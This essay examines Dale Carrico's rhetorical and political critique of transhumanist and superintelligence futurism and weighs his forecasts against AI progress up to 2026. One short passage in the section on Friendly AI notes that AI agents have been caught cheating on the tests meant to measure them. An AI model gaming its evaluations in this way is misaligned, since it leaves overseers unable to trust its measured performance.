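# Dale Carrico's critique of transhumanist and superintelligence futurism

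## Who Dale Carrico is and what he was arguing against

Dale Carrico is an American rhetorician who, from the mid-2000s, wrote against the idea that technology will soon carry people past the ordinary limits of human life. He attacked predictions of machines far more intelligent than any person, of lives with no natural end, and of material plenty for all. He called this "superlative" technology discourse, or superlativity, meaning talk that inflates real technical questions into promises of transcending human limits. He held that it works as a disguised religion and serves people who already have power. He made most of his case on his blog, Amor Mundi, where he mixed patient exposition with open insult and regularly called the believers "Robot Cultists."

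Carrico earned a doctorate in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2005, and taught there and at the San Francisco Art Institute. From 2004 to 2008 he was also a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. George Dvorsky, who helped found the institute, recalled in Gizmodo that he had joined the transhumanist movement hoping to steer it away from a Brave New World. So Carrico knew the people he went on to attack. The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon wrote in *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude* (2008) that Carrico understood the ideology better than any other antagonist he knew of.

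### The technoprogressive years

While still a doctoral student, Carrico (2004), in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, complained that "transhumanist" and "luddite" were poor labels. Knowing that someone is a transhumanist about screening embryos, you still can't say what they think of space elevators or mass automation. He proposed two looser "sensibilities". Bioconservatives oppose the genetic, prosthetic or cognitive modification of human beings in the name of nature. Tech-progressives (he soon settled on "technoprogressives") support it, provided that democratic authorities regulate it and that everyone affected gets a fair share of the costs, risks and benefits.

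Carrico gave a fuller statement the next June, in Amor Mundi's *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005). He wrote that people mistook him for a technophile because he thought technological development was the best hope of ending poverty and the last force in the world that might still be revolutionary. They also mistook him for a technophobe because he thought the same development would almost always be dangerous in the hands of national or corporate interests. He saw no conflict between these views.

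The essay also sets out a fairly concrete programme. Its first demand is a basic income for every citizen, which would let workers leave bad employers and would offset the concentration of wealth that automation brings. The second is single-payer healthcare, with a grant for people who want to modify their bodies. To decide whose choices count, he chose a deliberately weak rule, because a stricter test, such as "optimal" health, would impose conformity. Under his rule, a trait disqualifies someone's consent only if it makes the consent itself unintelligible. A deaf person who values deafness may therefore keep it, and someone who wants sexual reassignment may have it. The third demand is a democratic world federation, on the ground that planetary problems need planetary government.

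Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist and a frequent target of Carrico's blog, wrote in *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones* (2016) that Carrico "used to be a transhumanist himself a few years ago". Carrico's own words from the period don't support the label. In 2004 he found the label too monolithic, and said that he neither feared nor hoped for technologies that would make some people "more than human".

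Prisco has more of a point on substance. In the 2004 essay, Carrico wrote warmly of "morphological freedom", the right to alter one's own body and mind. In the 2005 essay, Carrico expected that within the lifetimes of millions of people then living, medicine would let at least some of them "renegotiate lifespans", and declared that converging nanoscale, biomedical, information and cognitive technologies promised "unprecedented human emancipation". Many transhumanists reading those lines would have taken Carrico for one of their own. But Prisco's dating is off, since Cannon was already calling Carrico an antagonist eight years earlier.

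The change shows most clearly in his vocabulary. In 2004 he wrote of "superlative technologies such as rejuvenation medicine or molecular manufacturing" without scorn. By August 2007 he was deriding talk of "converging" development, though he had used the word himself two years earlier. "Bioconservative" began as his own term of analysis, but by 2013 he was describing it as a word transhumanists use to deride their opponents. But the 2005 essay already had a hostile paragraph on "retro-futurists", technophiles who combined a faith in free markets with enthusiasm for technologies that did not exist, such as strong artificial intelligence and mind uploading.

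The open break came in the autumn of 2007, partly on the institute's website. IEET published his *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007), in which he wrote that nobody needs to join "a marginal Robot Cult" to take part in struggles over technology. It also published Prisco's "In Defense of Superlativity", which Carrico attacked on his blog in November. His fellowship ended the following year, which suggests a falling-out but doesn't prove one.

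Carrico thought that transhumanism without its superlatives would be technoprogressivism, a commitment to universal healthcare and pro-choice politics. Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, agreed that superlativity was nonsensical and harmful but denied that transhumanism depends on it. If Cannon is right, the critique applies only to a habit of exaggeration that some transhumanists have and could drop, whereas Carrico needed it to apply to transhumanism itself.

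### The movements he had in view

The people Carrico wrote about belonged to small, overlapping groups, some of which charged membership dues. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association (now Humanity+) and IEET, and then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, his account of the movement, goes back to Gilgamesh and the herb of life. Max More, another philosopher, founded the Extropy Institute and gave the Extropians their creed, a form of free-market transhumanism. Carrico quotes its slogan, "No death! No taxes!" More later ran the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, which practises cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

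Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence and transform the world, and often work to shape that event. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was their best-known forecaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, with whom Carrico quarrelled online in 2007, was a self-taught theorist who wanted to make sure that the first superintelligence would be "friendly". Eric Drexler had proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which self-replicating machines would build things molecule by molecule. Aubrey de Grey argued that people now alive might put off death indefinitely. According to Seen & Unseen's *Challenging transhumanism's quest to optimise our future*, the reasoning is that each medical advance need only extend life by more time than the next one takes to arrive. Advocates of uploading hoped to move a human mind from the brain to a computer.

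Carrico caricatured each of these groups in one line on Amor Mundi (2007). In his telling, Singularitarians await a "Robot God" that will be friendly or unfriendly "but either way will end human history". "Nanosantalogists" await tiny robots that will bring either abundance or a world reduced to goo, and either way an end to politics. "Technological Immortalists" await the end of mortality, by medicine or by uploading. The first two caricatures contain the observation that the good and bad outcomes would both end human argument about what to do next.

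All three sketches also use the word "imminent", which is less fair. In the piece Carrico was answering, Prisco noted that Kurzweil expected uploading within decades while others thought it would take thousands of years. By 2016 Prisco thought uploading was very unlikely to come in time for anyone now alive. He also insisted that transhumanists like him make plans rather than predictions.

### Reading a forecast as rhetoric

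Carrico approached forecasts as a rhetorician, mostly asking what a way of talking does for the people who speak and hear it now, rather than whether the forecast will come true. When the transhumanist Michael Anissimov adopted superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance as goals and asked how to achieve them, Carrico answered in *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* (Amor Mundi, 2009) that they were not really the sorts of things that anyone is meant to "achieve".

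Carrico's reply to Prisco illustrates the method. Prisco had argued roughly as follows: nothing is supernatural, so our bodies and minds are machines; I am "the information encoded in my brain"; so one day engineers will be able to move me to a longer-lasting support. On Amor Mundi, Carrico objected to the word "machine". He argued that the first step works only if everything that isn't supernatural is a machine, but machines are devised, and science can study weather and organisms that nobody devised. Calling the body a machine, he said, already half suggests that someone could devise a better one, which is what the argument was supposed to show. He added that information always sits in some material carrier, so talk of a self "migrating" out of its body may not even be coherent.

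I think this criticism is valid but limited, because the argument for uploading doesn't need the word. Prisco restated the argument years later, saying that the brain is a physical system that follows physical laws, and that if minds need a substrate with special properties, engineers will have to build one. Exposing a loaded metaphor weakens an argument for uploading but doesn't show that uploading is impossible.

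Carrico spent years on groups that he considered marginal and silly. Amor Mundi's *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007) gives two reasons. Powerful people find the groups' ideas useful, and extreme cases show ordinary thinking in a pure form. He says that reading Ayn Rand helps you understand free-market policy even if the officials who carry it out have never read her. In the same way, the Extropians interested him as a symptom of the 1990s internet boom. The ordinary thinking he had in mind was what he called mainstream futurology, which is the trend reports, scenarios and marketing of think tanks, consultancies and companies.

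Carrico took the idea of myth as depoliticised speech from the French critic Roland Barthes. For Barthes, a myth presents something that people made, and could have made differently, as natural. Carrico's chief example was "technology" in the singular. He argued that there are only particular tools and techniques, each with its own winners and losers, and that saying "technology" is advancing leaves out who wins and who loses. In an August 2007 post on Amor Mundi, he made the same criticism of "accelerating development", which he suspected was often just the growing volatility of financialised economies as seen by the people who benefit from them. He posed this as a question, "How often is...", and gave no count or other evidence, so it is a suggestion about what to look for.

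The larger influence on Carrico was the political theorist Hannah Arendt. He called her his hero in a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, and Amor Mundi, "love of the world", was her motto. His longest academic statement, *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), shows most clearly how he used her ideas. Arendt used the word "natality" for the idea that every birth brings into the world someone who may begin something nobody foresaw. Carrico drew from this his contrast between futurity, the openness of a present shared by people who disagree, and "The Future", a single projected destination.

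Arendt also distinguished power from force. She defined power as what people have when they act together, and a stronger body or a faster machine does not add to it. She also argued that whether a technical feat raises the stature of humanity is not a scientific question, so scientists can help answer it only as fellow citizens, in everyday language. Carrico adds that experts must make their knowledge plain enough for the public to weigh, "however difficult or even impossible" that might seem, but he does not say how.

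Carrico thought it proper to consider transhumanists' funders, organisations and friendships when reading their work, because they belong to a movement as well as making arguments. He conceded that what a critic considers close reading may feel like hate speech to a member. He also wrote that transhumanists' rejection of his interpretations of their work is "usually neither here nor there". Literary critics routinely work this way, but in a dispute over whether a device can exist, it lets the critic avoid answering the engineer.

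Carrico also went beyond rhetoric and made claims that can be judged true or false. On Amor Mundi (2009), he told an opponent to check citation indexes, which would show how far superlative claims were from scientific consensus. In 2013 he wrote that champions of artificial intelligence had "always only failed" in expecting its imminent arrival. If their assumptions were as wrongheaded as they seemed, he argued, Moore's Law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) was no more likely to produce superintelligence soon than a growing pile of sand.

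### The main texts

Carrico never put the critique into a single book-length argument. The pieces that matter most are these:

- **"Transformation Not Transcendence"**, by his own account the first piece he wrote against superlative discourse, "a few years" before October 2007. It compares the hoped-for powers of posthumans with the attributes of God.
- **The "Superlative Summary"**, an index on the blog that gathered his posts on the subject. It existed by October 2007.
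- **The schema of October 2007**, which sets out that comparison term by term.
- **The reply to Prisco of November 2007**, which reduces the case to five charges: superlative talk is unrealistic in ways that spoil public debate; it stirs up irrational fears and fantasies; it breeds faith-like groups; it suits those in power whatever its speakers intend; and it shows in extreme form what is wrong with mainstream talk of progress.
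- ***The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (2008)**, a post from April of that year on the politics of the movements.
- **"Superlative Futurology" (2009)**, in the Greek journal Re-public, a summary for beginners that P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism* introduced to its own readers.
- **The 2013 essay in the journal Existenz**, which draws seven distinctions: technologies and technology, progress and destiny, mainstream futurology and superlative futurism, superlativity and "supernativity" (his word for the bioconservative cult of nature), posthumanism and transhumanism, futurist discourses and futurist subcultures, and futurity and The Future.

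He kept the blog going alongside these. Amor Mundi's *Top Posts for 2012* (2012) includes "An Open Letter to the Robot Cultists" and "The Unbearable Stasis of 'Accelerating Change'". In January 2016 Prisco still called himself an avid reader, though he noticed fewer insults: "I guess we are getting old." There is little record of Carrico's activity after that. No comment by him on the AI systems released since 2022 has come to light, which is weak evidence that he made none.

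## The argument that superintelligence is a religious idea presented as science

Carrico begins the case that futurism works as a religion by comparing God's attributes with what futurists expect from technology. Theologians have traditionally held that God knows everything, can do everything and is wholly good, and Carrico called these attributes the omnipredicates. In the schema of October 2007, Carrico paired each attribute with a futurist expectation, and each expectation with an ordinary good that people already produce by working together. The last column of the table gives the practical questions that, as Carrico argued in 2013, each promise takes over and inflates.

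| Attribute of God | Superlative promise | Ordinary good behind it | Practical questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Warranted knowledge | Network security, usable software |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity (in 2013, "supercapacitation") | Consensual healthcare | Medical research, access to care |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Commonwealth | General welfare |

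Warranted knowledge is belief that has passed the tests proper to its field. Consensual healthcare is medicine that informed people freely choose, and commonwealth is public investment and shared problem-solving. Carrico thought each futurist promise gets its meaning from one of these ordinary goods and its emotional pull from an attribute of God, and he argued that futurists acknowledge neither source. In his view, any definite meaning "superintelligence" has comes from what people already know and can do, while the excitement comes from the old idea of an all-knowing mind.

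Carrico compared futurists to a child who can't imagine an infinite God and so pictures a bearded old man in a stone chair. In this comparison, superintelligence is the old man, something people can picture in place of something nobody can. He didn't accuse anyone of expecting literal omnipotence, and he noted that omnipotence and omniscience conflict, since a being able to do anything could hardly know everything in advance.

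Anne Corwin, who casually accepted the transhumanist label, identified a weakness in the middle row. In a comment on the blog copy, *A Superlative Schema* (2007), she objected that a very long-lived person can still be killed by a truck, so long life is not much like omnipotence. Carrico replied that he was proposing correlations, not strict parallels. The blog copy now uses the broader term "supercapacitation", as does the 2013 essay, where it covers enhancement and uploading as well as long life. The new term fits omnipotence better but makes the schema harder to refute, because almost any hoped-for gain in human powers now belongs in that row.

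The God of the omnipredicates is infinite, but Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon, replied to Carrico that some theologies concern gods who progress. Hopes modelled on those gods need no absolutes, so Cannon thought transhumanism could drop its superlatives and still be more than technoprogressivism. He also welcomed the features that Carrico found cult-like, because he thought they make an ideology last. He expected something like Mormonism or transhumanism to outlast any creed of "eloquent moderation". Cannon's reply is good because he accepts the likeness to religion and shows that little follows from it.

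### How network security becomes Friendly AI

The first row is Carrico's clearest example. The real problems are malicious software, automated weapons, surveillance and programs that get in their users' way. In his account, futurists first imagine all this software as a single being with a will of its own. The urgent question for them is then whether that being will be kind to humanity, or "Friendly", in Yudkowsky's word. They reason that nobody could correct so powerful a being afterwards, so a few far-sighted people must build a good one before somebody careless builds a bad one. By this stage they are no longer discussing the original problems or the remedies that Carrico proposed on Amor Mundi, such as international policing of malware, conventions on automated weapons and an end to secret military budgets.

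He also thought the fantasy did harm in the present. His example, taken from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, was the word processor that "corrects" things that aren't mistakes. He argued that programmers put up with this because they see the software as an early form of a machine that will one day have real judgement. In the comments on *Superlative Church* (2007), Prisco said that he hated such features and always turned them off, "despite" his confidence that real AI would come relatively soon. Carrico took that confidence as proof that the belief had distorted Prisco's thinking. Prisco looks more like a counterexample, since he held the belief and rejected the software anyway.

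In a comment on Carrico's *superlative summary* (2007), a baffled reader who signed as "Utilitarian" objected that people who fear computer viruses aren't afraid of agents, so one fear could hardly have grown out of the other. Carrico replied that every fear about technology is ultimately a fear about agency, about being powerless or all-powerful. He added that malware was the closest this kind of talk came "to touching ground".

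The two subjects have since become more closely connected. AI agents now write and run code on their own, and researchers have repeatedly caught them cheating on the tests meant to measure them. Carrico was right that such worries would become practical problems in network security. He also insisted that Singularitarian ideas clarify nothing about such problems, but engineers who want to contain a program that cheats on its tests have to ask what goal it is pursuing, a question that people worried about Friendly AI had been asking for years.

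### Faith in its proper place

Carrico was not attacking faith as such. He was a cheerful atheist who said that giving up pepperoni had been much harder than giving up God. On Amor Mundi he distinguished scientific, moral, aesthetic, ethical and political beliefs, and held that each kind has its own purpose and its own tests. He used "moral" for beliefs that bind a particular community together and "ethical" for beliefs that make a claim on everyone. He had no objection to religion serving moral and aesthetic purposes.

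Carrico used the example of Santa Claus to explain the limit to Prisco. Someone could believe in Santa, he said, and still be a good political ally. He objected when believers wanted schools to teach Santa science in place of Darwin, or published policy papers on elf toymaking as the answer to world poverty. Likewise, people could enjoy the Singularity as they enjoy science fiction, which Carrico loved, but he objected when they presented it as science or used it to settle questions on which other people have a right to be heard.

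A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true, as Utilitarian pointed out. People take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics from the same motive, but only antibiotics work. Critics could also find religious features in environmentalism, socialism or the animal welfare movement. They therefore have to examine the substance of the claims about superintelligence, which Utilitarian thought "vastly, vastly more plausible" than that of any religion. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* also makes Carrico's comparison with religion. It opens by setting Yudkowsky's beliefs beside those of the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

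In a post collected with *Superlative Strategery* (2009), Carrico answered that futurists had not earned a technical discussion. He argued that their claims were so far from scientific consensus that the proper question was what made them "so desirable and so plausible" to the people who held them. The religious reading of superintelligence can therefore be no stronger than his claim that the science was missing. It makes sense to look for psychological reasons why people hold a belief when the evidence for it is poor, but when the evidence is good, they may hold it because of that evidence.

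### A subculture as well as a set of claims

Carrico had another reason to examine the people making the claims. In *Superlative Church*, he argued that shared enthusiasm for particular outcomes holds futurist groups together, so a member who seriously doubts the outcome also risks losing friendships and an identity. He therefore predicted that members would take criticism as persecution and that the group's picture of the future would hardly change.

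Prisco had compared his transhumanist identity with being gay. He explained that he meant to compare Carrico's attitude with homophobia, because both exclude people from politics over private preferences that have nothing to do with it. To Carrico, this was exactly the confusion of disagreement with defamation that he had predicted. Corwin agreed with Carrico about the analogy, arguing that nobody beats people up for being transhumanists. But Carrico's reply also has a weakness, because he regularly called these people Robot Cultists, and some of them would have taken offence whether or not his theory was true.

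As evidence for the second prediction, he listed books and stories going back to around 1990 that promise the same technologies and praise the same visionaries. He called the result a prophecy of change "that never seems to change". The best evidence against him comes from an ally, a regular commenter who signed as jimf and was at least as hostile to the movement. Under *A Superlative Schema*, jimf described how the movement's leading AI theorist had changed position over ten years. The theorist first saw AI as humanity's worthy successor, then as its rescuer from death and disaster, and then as the main danger. Although jimf thought each position was sillier than the one before, the changes show that the vision was not static. Michael Anissimov also told Carrico, in the comments on *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing* (2007), that reasonable transhumanists would drop their pet projects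 if physics ruled them out.

The accuracy of the word "cult" is more doubtful. jimf used a definition in which a cult has a leader whom nobody may challenge. Utilitarian replied by listing prominent figures who criticised one another freely, including Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. A blogger at The New Atlantis, who otherwise applauded Carrico, thought the comparison was mostly wrong. The blogger added that transhumanists care more about biological enhancement than about robots, and that the phrase "Robot Cultists" made Carrico sound "as insular as his targets".

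The comments under that post contain evidence for both sides. A cryonicist whom jimf credited with coining the word "singularitarian" dismissed "the AI delusion", which suggests that members could dissent. But jimf also quoted Mike Darwin, another cryonicist, who complained in 2011 that cryonics organisations had systematically purged people who wouldn't adopt an all-positive view of the future, partly because that view brought in customers. Carrico's account of group loyalty seems to fit some of these organisations quite well. It fits the wider movement less well, and it leaves out the possibility that some people believed in powerful AI because they had thought about it and been persuaded.

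### The dilemma for Anissimov

Carrico's tightest argument is in his 2009 reply to Anissimov, who had embraced the three superlatives as a perfect summary of what transhumanists want. It runs like this:

1. Anissimov presents superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance as more ambitious versions of ordinary healthcare, software and manufacturing.
2. Either these goals amount to what people in those fields already pursue, or they are at odds with it.
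3. If they amount to the same thing, almost nobody opposes them, and supporting them requires no movement.
4. If they are at odds with it, they have nothing to do with actual science.
5. Either way the movement adds nothing to science, so its members must be getting something else from it, which Carrico took to be the pleasure of belonging.

The second step leaves out the case that Anissimov had in mind. A goal can grow out of present research, depend on the same methods and be judged by the same evidence, and still go far beyond what anyone in the field is trying to do. For example, someone who wants to slow ageing itself needs the same biology as someone who wants to treat heart disease.

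The third step is also weak, because people can approve of a goal and do nothing about it. Utilitarian had already given Carrico two examples. Activists changed how much money went into HIV research, although nobody had been in favour of the disease. Efforts to track dangerous asteroids started late because funders waited for more certainty than they needed. A movement can matter a good deal in such cases even if it contributes no science of its own.

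Carrico argued that the superlatives weren't goals at all because they had no definite effect on what anyone did. For AI this has turned out to be wrong. The companies now leading the field do ordinary computing work, and several of them do it with the declared aim of building machines more capable than people. That aim affects whom they hire, how much money they raise and which experiments they run. The dilemma does still count against Anissimov's claim that success was "seemingly inevitable" so long as civilisation kept progressing and avoided catastrophe, because a goal that grows out of present research may be reasonable without being certain to succeed.

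Prisco distinguished plans from predictions to answer the charge that transhumanists treat their future as inevitable. He wrote that when transhumanists like him say something "will" happen, they are stating an intention. In his words, "we are confident that we can do it". This removes the suggestion of prophecy, but a plan still depends on a forecast that it can work, and Prisco's confidence is such a forecast.

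In 2007 Prisco expected real AI relatively soon. In 2016 he told fellow transhumanists to accept that superintelligent AI, uploading and the rest weren't "arriving anytime soon" and to find ways of coping. His own way, which he called openly religious, was to hope that future science would resurrect the dead. His example strongly supports Carrico's argument, but by 2016 Prisco had probably become too cautious about AI.

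### The forecasts in December 2026

In 2007 Carrico had good reason to call the field marginal. Bailey (2007) put attendance at that September's Singularity Summit, the movement's main gathering, at about 600 in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* The next month Anissimov predicted that advanced AI and molecular nanotechnology would attract increasing funding over the next couple of decades. Carrico replied in *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing* that in twenty years people would still find "Robot Gods" on the science-fiction shelves. He also guessed that Drexler, but not Yudkowsky, was likely to be remembered.

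The twenty years run out in October 2027, and Anissimov has clearly won on AI. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, largely for AI. Drexler's molecular manufacturing has attracted no similar investment, and Yudkowsky is now probably better known than Drexler. Carrico's claim that no serious field or money stood behind superintelligence was roughly fair when he made it, but it was a very poor guide to what would happen.

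His 2013 remark that AI's champions had "always only failed" in expecting its imminent arrival also had some basis. Utilitarian, who took superintelligence seriously, had granted that some enthusiasts were "visibly miscalibrated". One of them was Goertzel, who had estimated that five million dollars would be enough to bring about the Singularity. But a run of premature forecasts shows only that the forecasters were early. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. AI has since settled open problems in research mathematics.

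AI is also getting good at AI research. It now writes much of the leading laboratories' code and helps to design and run their experiments. In 2007 Carrico put the chance of anyone building a superintelligence "close to zero", though he denied claiming certainty. That estimate now looks indefensible, even though current systems are not all-knowing and people can argue about whether any of them is superintelligent yet.

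Carrico compared Moore's Law with a pile of sand or abacuses only on the condition that the assumptions of AI's advocates were as wrongheaded as they seemed. He was right that faster chips alone would not be enough, since researchers also had to find methods for using them. But the assumption he most disliked was that intelligence did not need a body, a social life or a history. That assumption was sound for a large class of intellectual work, since machines with no bodies now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

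Carrico could reply that none of this is intelligence. In 2007 he refused to discuss whether superintelligence was feasible until its advocates showed that they knew what "intelligent" meant. They did have a definition, though Carrico's account of his quarrel with Yudkowsky that October is mostly mockery. jimf had quoted Yudkowsky's view, from 2004, under the *superlative summary*: "Intelligence is the power to know more accurately and choose between futures."

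Carrico would have found this far too narrow. In April 2009 he posted a passage in which Arendt says that giant computers prove only that calculation was never the highest human capacity. She may well be right, but if nothing a machine achieved could ever count as intelligence, then denying that machines will be intelligent is not a prediction about what they will do.

Carrico was more accurate than his opponents about who could build advanced AI. Nick Tarleton had suggested that it could let small groups reach superlative goals largely on their own, and Carrico firmly disagreed in *Still More on Superlativity* (2007). He also wrote on Amor Mundi that only corporations and militaries would have the resources to build such a machine, and the leading systems of 2026 do come from very large companies.

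Carrico's scepticism about the other superlatives (uploading, immortality and abundance) has lost little force for now, though AI may speed up the relevant research. A machine's ability to prove theorems is not evidence that a mind can leave its brain, or that anyone now alive will escape death. Abundance hasn't arrived either, since most people still have to work for a living and argue over who gets what.

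Carrico's reading of motives is the hardest part of his argument to test, because people can believe something true for bad reasons. The heads of several leading AI companies have publicly predicted machines that outdo people at most intellectual work within a few years. Carrico would presumably have seen such predictions as preaching or salesmanship. But they also work with the technology every day and see new models before the public does, so they may be better informed. The predictions alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

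## The argument that AI futurism serves those already in power

Carrico's political argument does not depend on the forecasts being false, because a prediction can be sincere, and even come true, while helping some people at the expense of others. The argument starts from his complaint that talk of "technology" in the singular leaves out who wins and who loses. He said much the same of progress, which he saw as always progress towards somebody's ends. People who call an outcome inevitable leave out both the winners and the ends, so neither is debated and existing arrangements go unchallenged. This benefits what he called incumbent interests, the people and institutions that already hold wealth and power.

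### Whose technology and whose progress

In his 2013 essay, Carrico wanted people to ask of any technology who makes it, who maintains it and who has a stake in it. He defended the historical Luddites on these grounds. They were skilled users of tools, he wrote, and they correctly feared that the rich were using certain machines to concentrate wealth at their expense. Calling them enemies of "technology" misses the point of their protest.

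In discussing progress, Carrico drew on the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who had argued in *The Abolition of Man* that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people, who may or may not let others benefit from it. Carrico added that we can use knowledge to tell whether we are getting closer to a goal, but not to choose the goal. His main example was "enhancement", a word that sounds like plain praise only until someone asks who is better off and for what purpose. Training, drugs and surgery may improve an athlete, but few people want to be athletes, fewer succeed, and none remain athletes for life. Drilling pupils for compulsory exams may also count as enhancement, even if it somewhat weakens their critical sense.

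The physicist Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, accepted much of this. But in *Does transhumanism matter?* (2015), he wrote, "Ultimately, I think I do believe that there has been progress." He pointed to his grandmother's childhood in rural North Wales, with no electricity and hardly any healthcare. He thought past disappointments showed that societies should have steered their technologies better, and perhaps could have under better political conditions.

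Carrico replied in *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms* (2015) that he too celebrated useful inventions, but would call a change progressive only if it shared the costs, risks and benefits fairly among the people it affected, as they themselves judged them. He argued that the people who benefited most from new technologies had rarely been those who bore the costs, and he refused to call that progress even when he later benefited himself.

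Carrico and Jones partly disagree about what the word "progress" means, since Carrico includes fairness in its definition. But Jones's example is good even on Carrico's terms, because electric light and antibiotics serve so many different ends that people who agree on little else still want them. Carrico's second step is a sound reason to ask what an improvement is for, but it doesn't show that improvements are always narrow or disputed.

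### Inevitability and The Future

According to Carrico, futurists avoid arguments about goals in two ways. They treat their own goals as neutral, so that disagreement looks impossible, or they treat the outcome as inevitable, which makes objecting look pointless. He listed predictions that had been presented as inevitable but failed. Nuclear power was supposed to be too cheap to meter. The internet was supposed to deepen democracy, but it brought surveillance and targeted advertising. Automation was supposed to bring leisure for everyone, but most of the gains went to the rich.

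Carrico's most useful example is his claim that US senators were quoting futurologists on rising life expectancy to justify raising the retirement and Medicare ages, although the life expectancy of people who work for a living was not rising nearly as fast. A forecast about the whole population was thus used to justify taking benefits away from some of its members. But he named no senator and gave no figures.

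Carrico's contrast between futurity and The Future explains why he thought this was worse than ordinary bad forecasting. Following Arendt, he held that nobody can know in advance what an action will lead to, and that this uncertainty leaves room for politics. Someone who describes The Future projects present wishes and fears forward, then treats other people as means of getting there. Arendt, citing Engels, had argued that violence always needs instruments. Carrico applied this to forecasts that promise control over history. He thought they turn people who could act together into instruments of a plan, so he called closing off futurity a kind of violence. In a series of tweets, Carrico (2016) added that futurology gives technological change "a coherence reassuring to elite incumbents".

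"Violence" is a strong word for a forecast, and people can hardly act together without making forecasts. Carrico accepted the warnings of climate scientists and said that every real discipline has "a foresight dimension", so his objection must be to forecasts that lack scientific support or that present a choice as inevitable. Progress in AI has removed much of the basis for the first objection. The second still applies, because even a correct forecast that machines will do most office work leaves open who will own the machines and what will happen to the office workers.

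### Why a fringe matters

Carrico distrusted the basic tools of mainstream futurology, the trend and the scenario. He argued that a trend is a story someone assembles after the fact and then projects forward, so trend reports are often "prescriptions masquerading as descriptions". Scenarios restrict debate differently. A consultant who presents four possible futures looks open-minded but has already reduced the public's choices to four, usually ones that suit established organisations.

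Carrico argues that transhumanists take the same habits to an extreme. The advertiser's promise of a cream against ageing becomes the techno-immortalist's promise to end ageing, and bankers' preference for financial products over factories becomes a wish, among advocates of uploading, to leave the material body altogether. He called the fringe a "reductio ad absurdum of our conventional wisdom", meaning that people who laugh at the extreme version might then notice what is wrong with the ordinary one.

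That argument rests on resemblance, but two groups can talk alike without either influencing the other. Carrico also warned, in a 2008 comment on Amor Mundi, that futurist groups could become much more dangerous if they found the right funding or organisation. In the passage that P2P Foundation reproduced, he said that most of the reactionary movements of the modern age began as marginal subcultures, full of young men sure that they understood history.

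This warning has proved more accurate than his forecasts about AI. *Cosmos politanism*, a history of transhumanist ideas about world order, describes how the movement's public profile, funding and claims to intellectual legitimacy changed greatly over three decades, and how philosophers at Oxford gave it much scholarly credibility.

In a comment on a 2009 post, Michael Anissimov asked Carrico which incumbent interests "Robot God cultism" was supposed to be helping. The question was fair at the time. The obvious answer today is the large technology companies, but two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not exist when Carrico made his case. They became powerful partly with money from older technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. So AI futurism has served incumbents and also helped create new ones, which Carrico's talk of incumbent interests doesn't really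 cover.

Prisco conceded that there was "something true here" but thought that Carrico and Jones saw only one side. He wrote that incumbents try to exploit every new technology while other people try to use technology to give power back to the public, and he placed transhumanism with the second group. His examples were the internet and Bitcoin, though he said incumbents were taking over both.

### Hughes and the democratic transhumanists

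James Hughes, a sociologist and a leading figure at IEET, was harder for Carrico to criticize because the two agreed about so much. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) described twentieth-century politics as a contest along two lines, economic and cultural, and he wanted a left-wing transhumanism. He supported a basic income and argued that automation could free people from work, but only if they acted collectively. In 2005 he and Carrico sat on a panel together about basic income.

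Carrico replied in 2009 that Hughes had misdescribed his own movement. He said that Hughes presented support for a basic income as typical of transhumanists, when very few of them wanted one, and treated the Singularity as a marginal belief, when most took some version of it seriously. Carrico also distrusted the "big tent" in which socialists and free-marketeers were united by enthusiasm for technology. He thought they could get along only by setting aside the questions of ownership and distribution that mattered most, and that doing so helped the right.

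Carrico offered no count of what transhumanists believed, a regular weakness in his critique. In 2008, a commenter called "bambi" asked him to name cases of transhumanists wanting to get around democracy. Carrico admitted on Amor Mundi that such requests had "a certain undeniable force", but he called the search for examples "a fool's game" and proposed that critics compile a shared wiki instead.

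Hughes (2010) provided some evidence for Carrico's argument in *Problems of Transhumanism*. He reported that the World Transhumanist Association had asked its members in 2005 and 2007 whether multi-party democracies with civil liberties were the best existing political systems, and a third did not say yes. He quoted Max More, who hoped to improve on "monkey politics", and the billionaire Peter Thiel, who wanted an escape from politics "in all its forms". He also quoted Yudkowsky's view that raising a hundred million dollars is vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

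These figures support Carrico's worry but not his verdict on the whole movement, since the other two-thirds presumably endorsed democracy. Hughes collected the evidence to argue that transhumanists should win majorities for a technoprogressive platform. He thought better-informed citizens, helped by the technologies transhumanists favour, would strengthen democracy.

Libertarians attacked Hughes from the other side. An essay in Reason accused him of "fetishizing democratic decision-making over the protection of minority rights". Carrico faces the same problem, because he wanted people to have a say in decisions that affect them and also wanted individuals to be free to change their own bodies. A majority may vote to ban a treatment that an informed adult wants, and Carrico doesn't say clearly which principle should then take priority.

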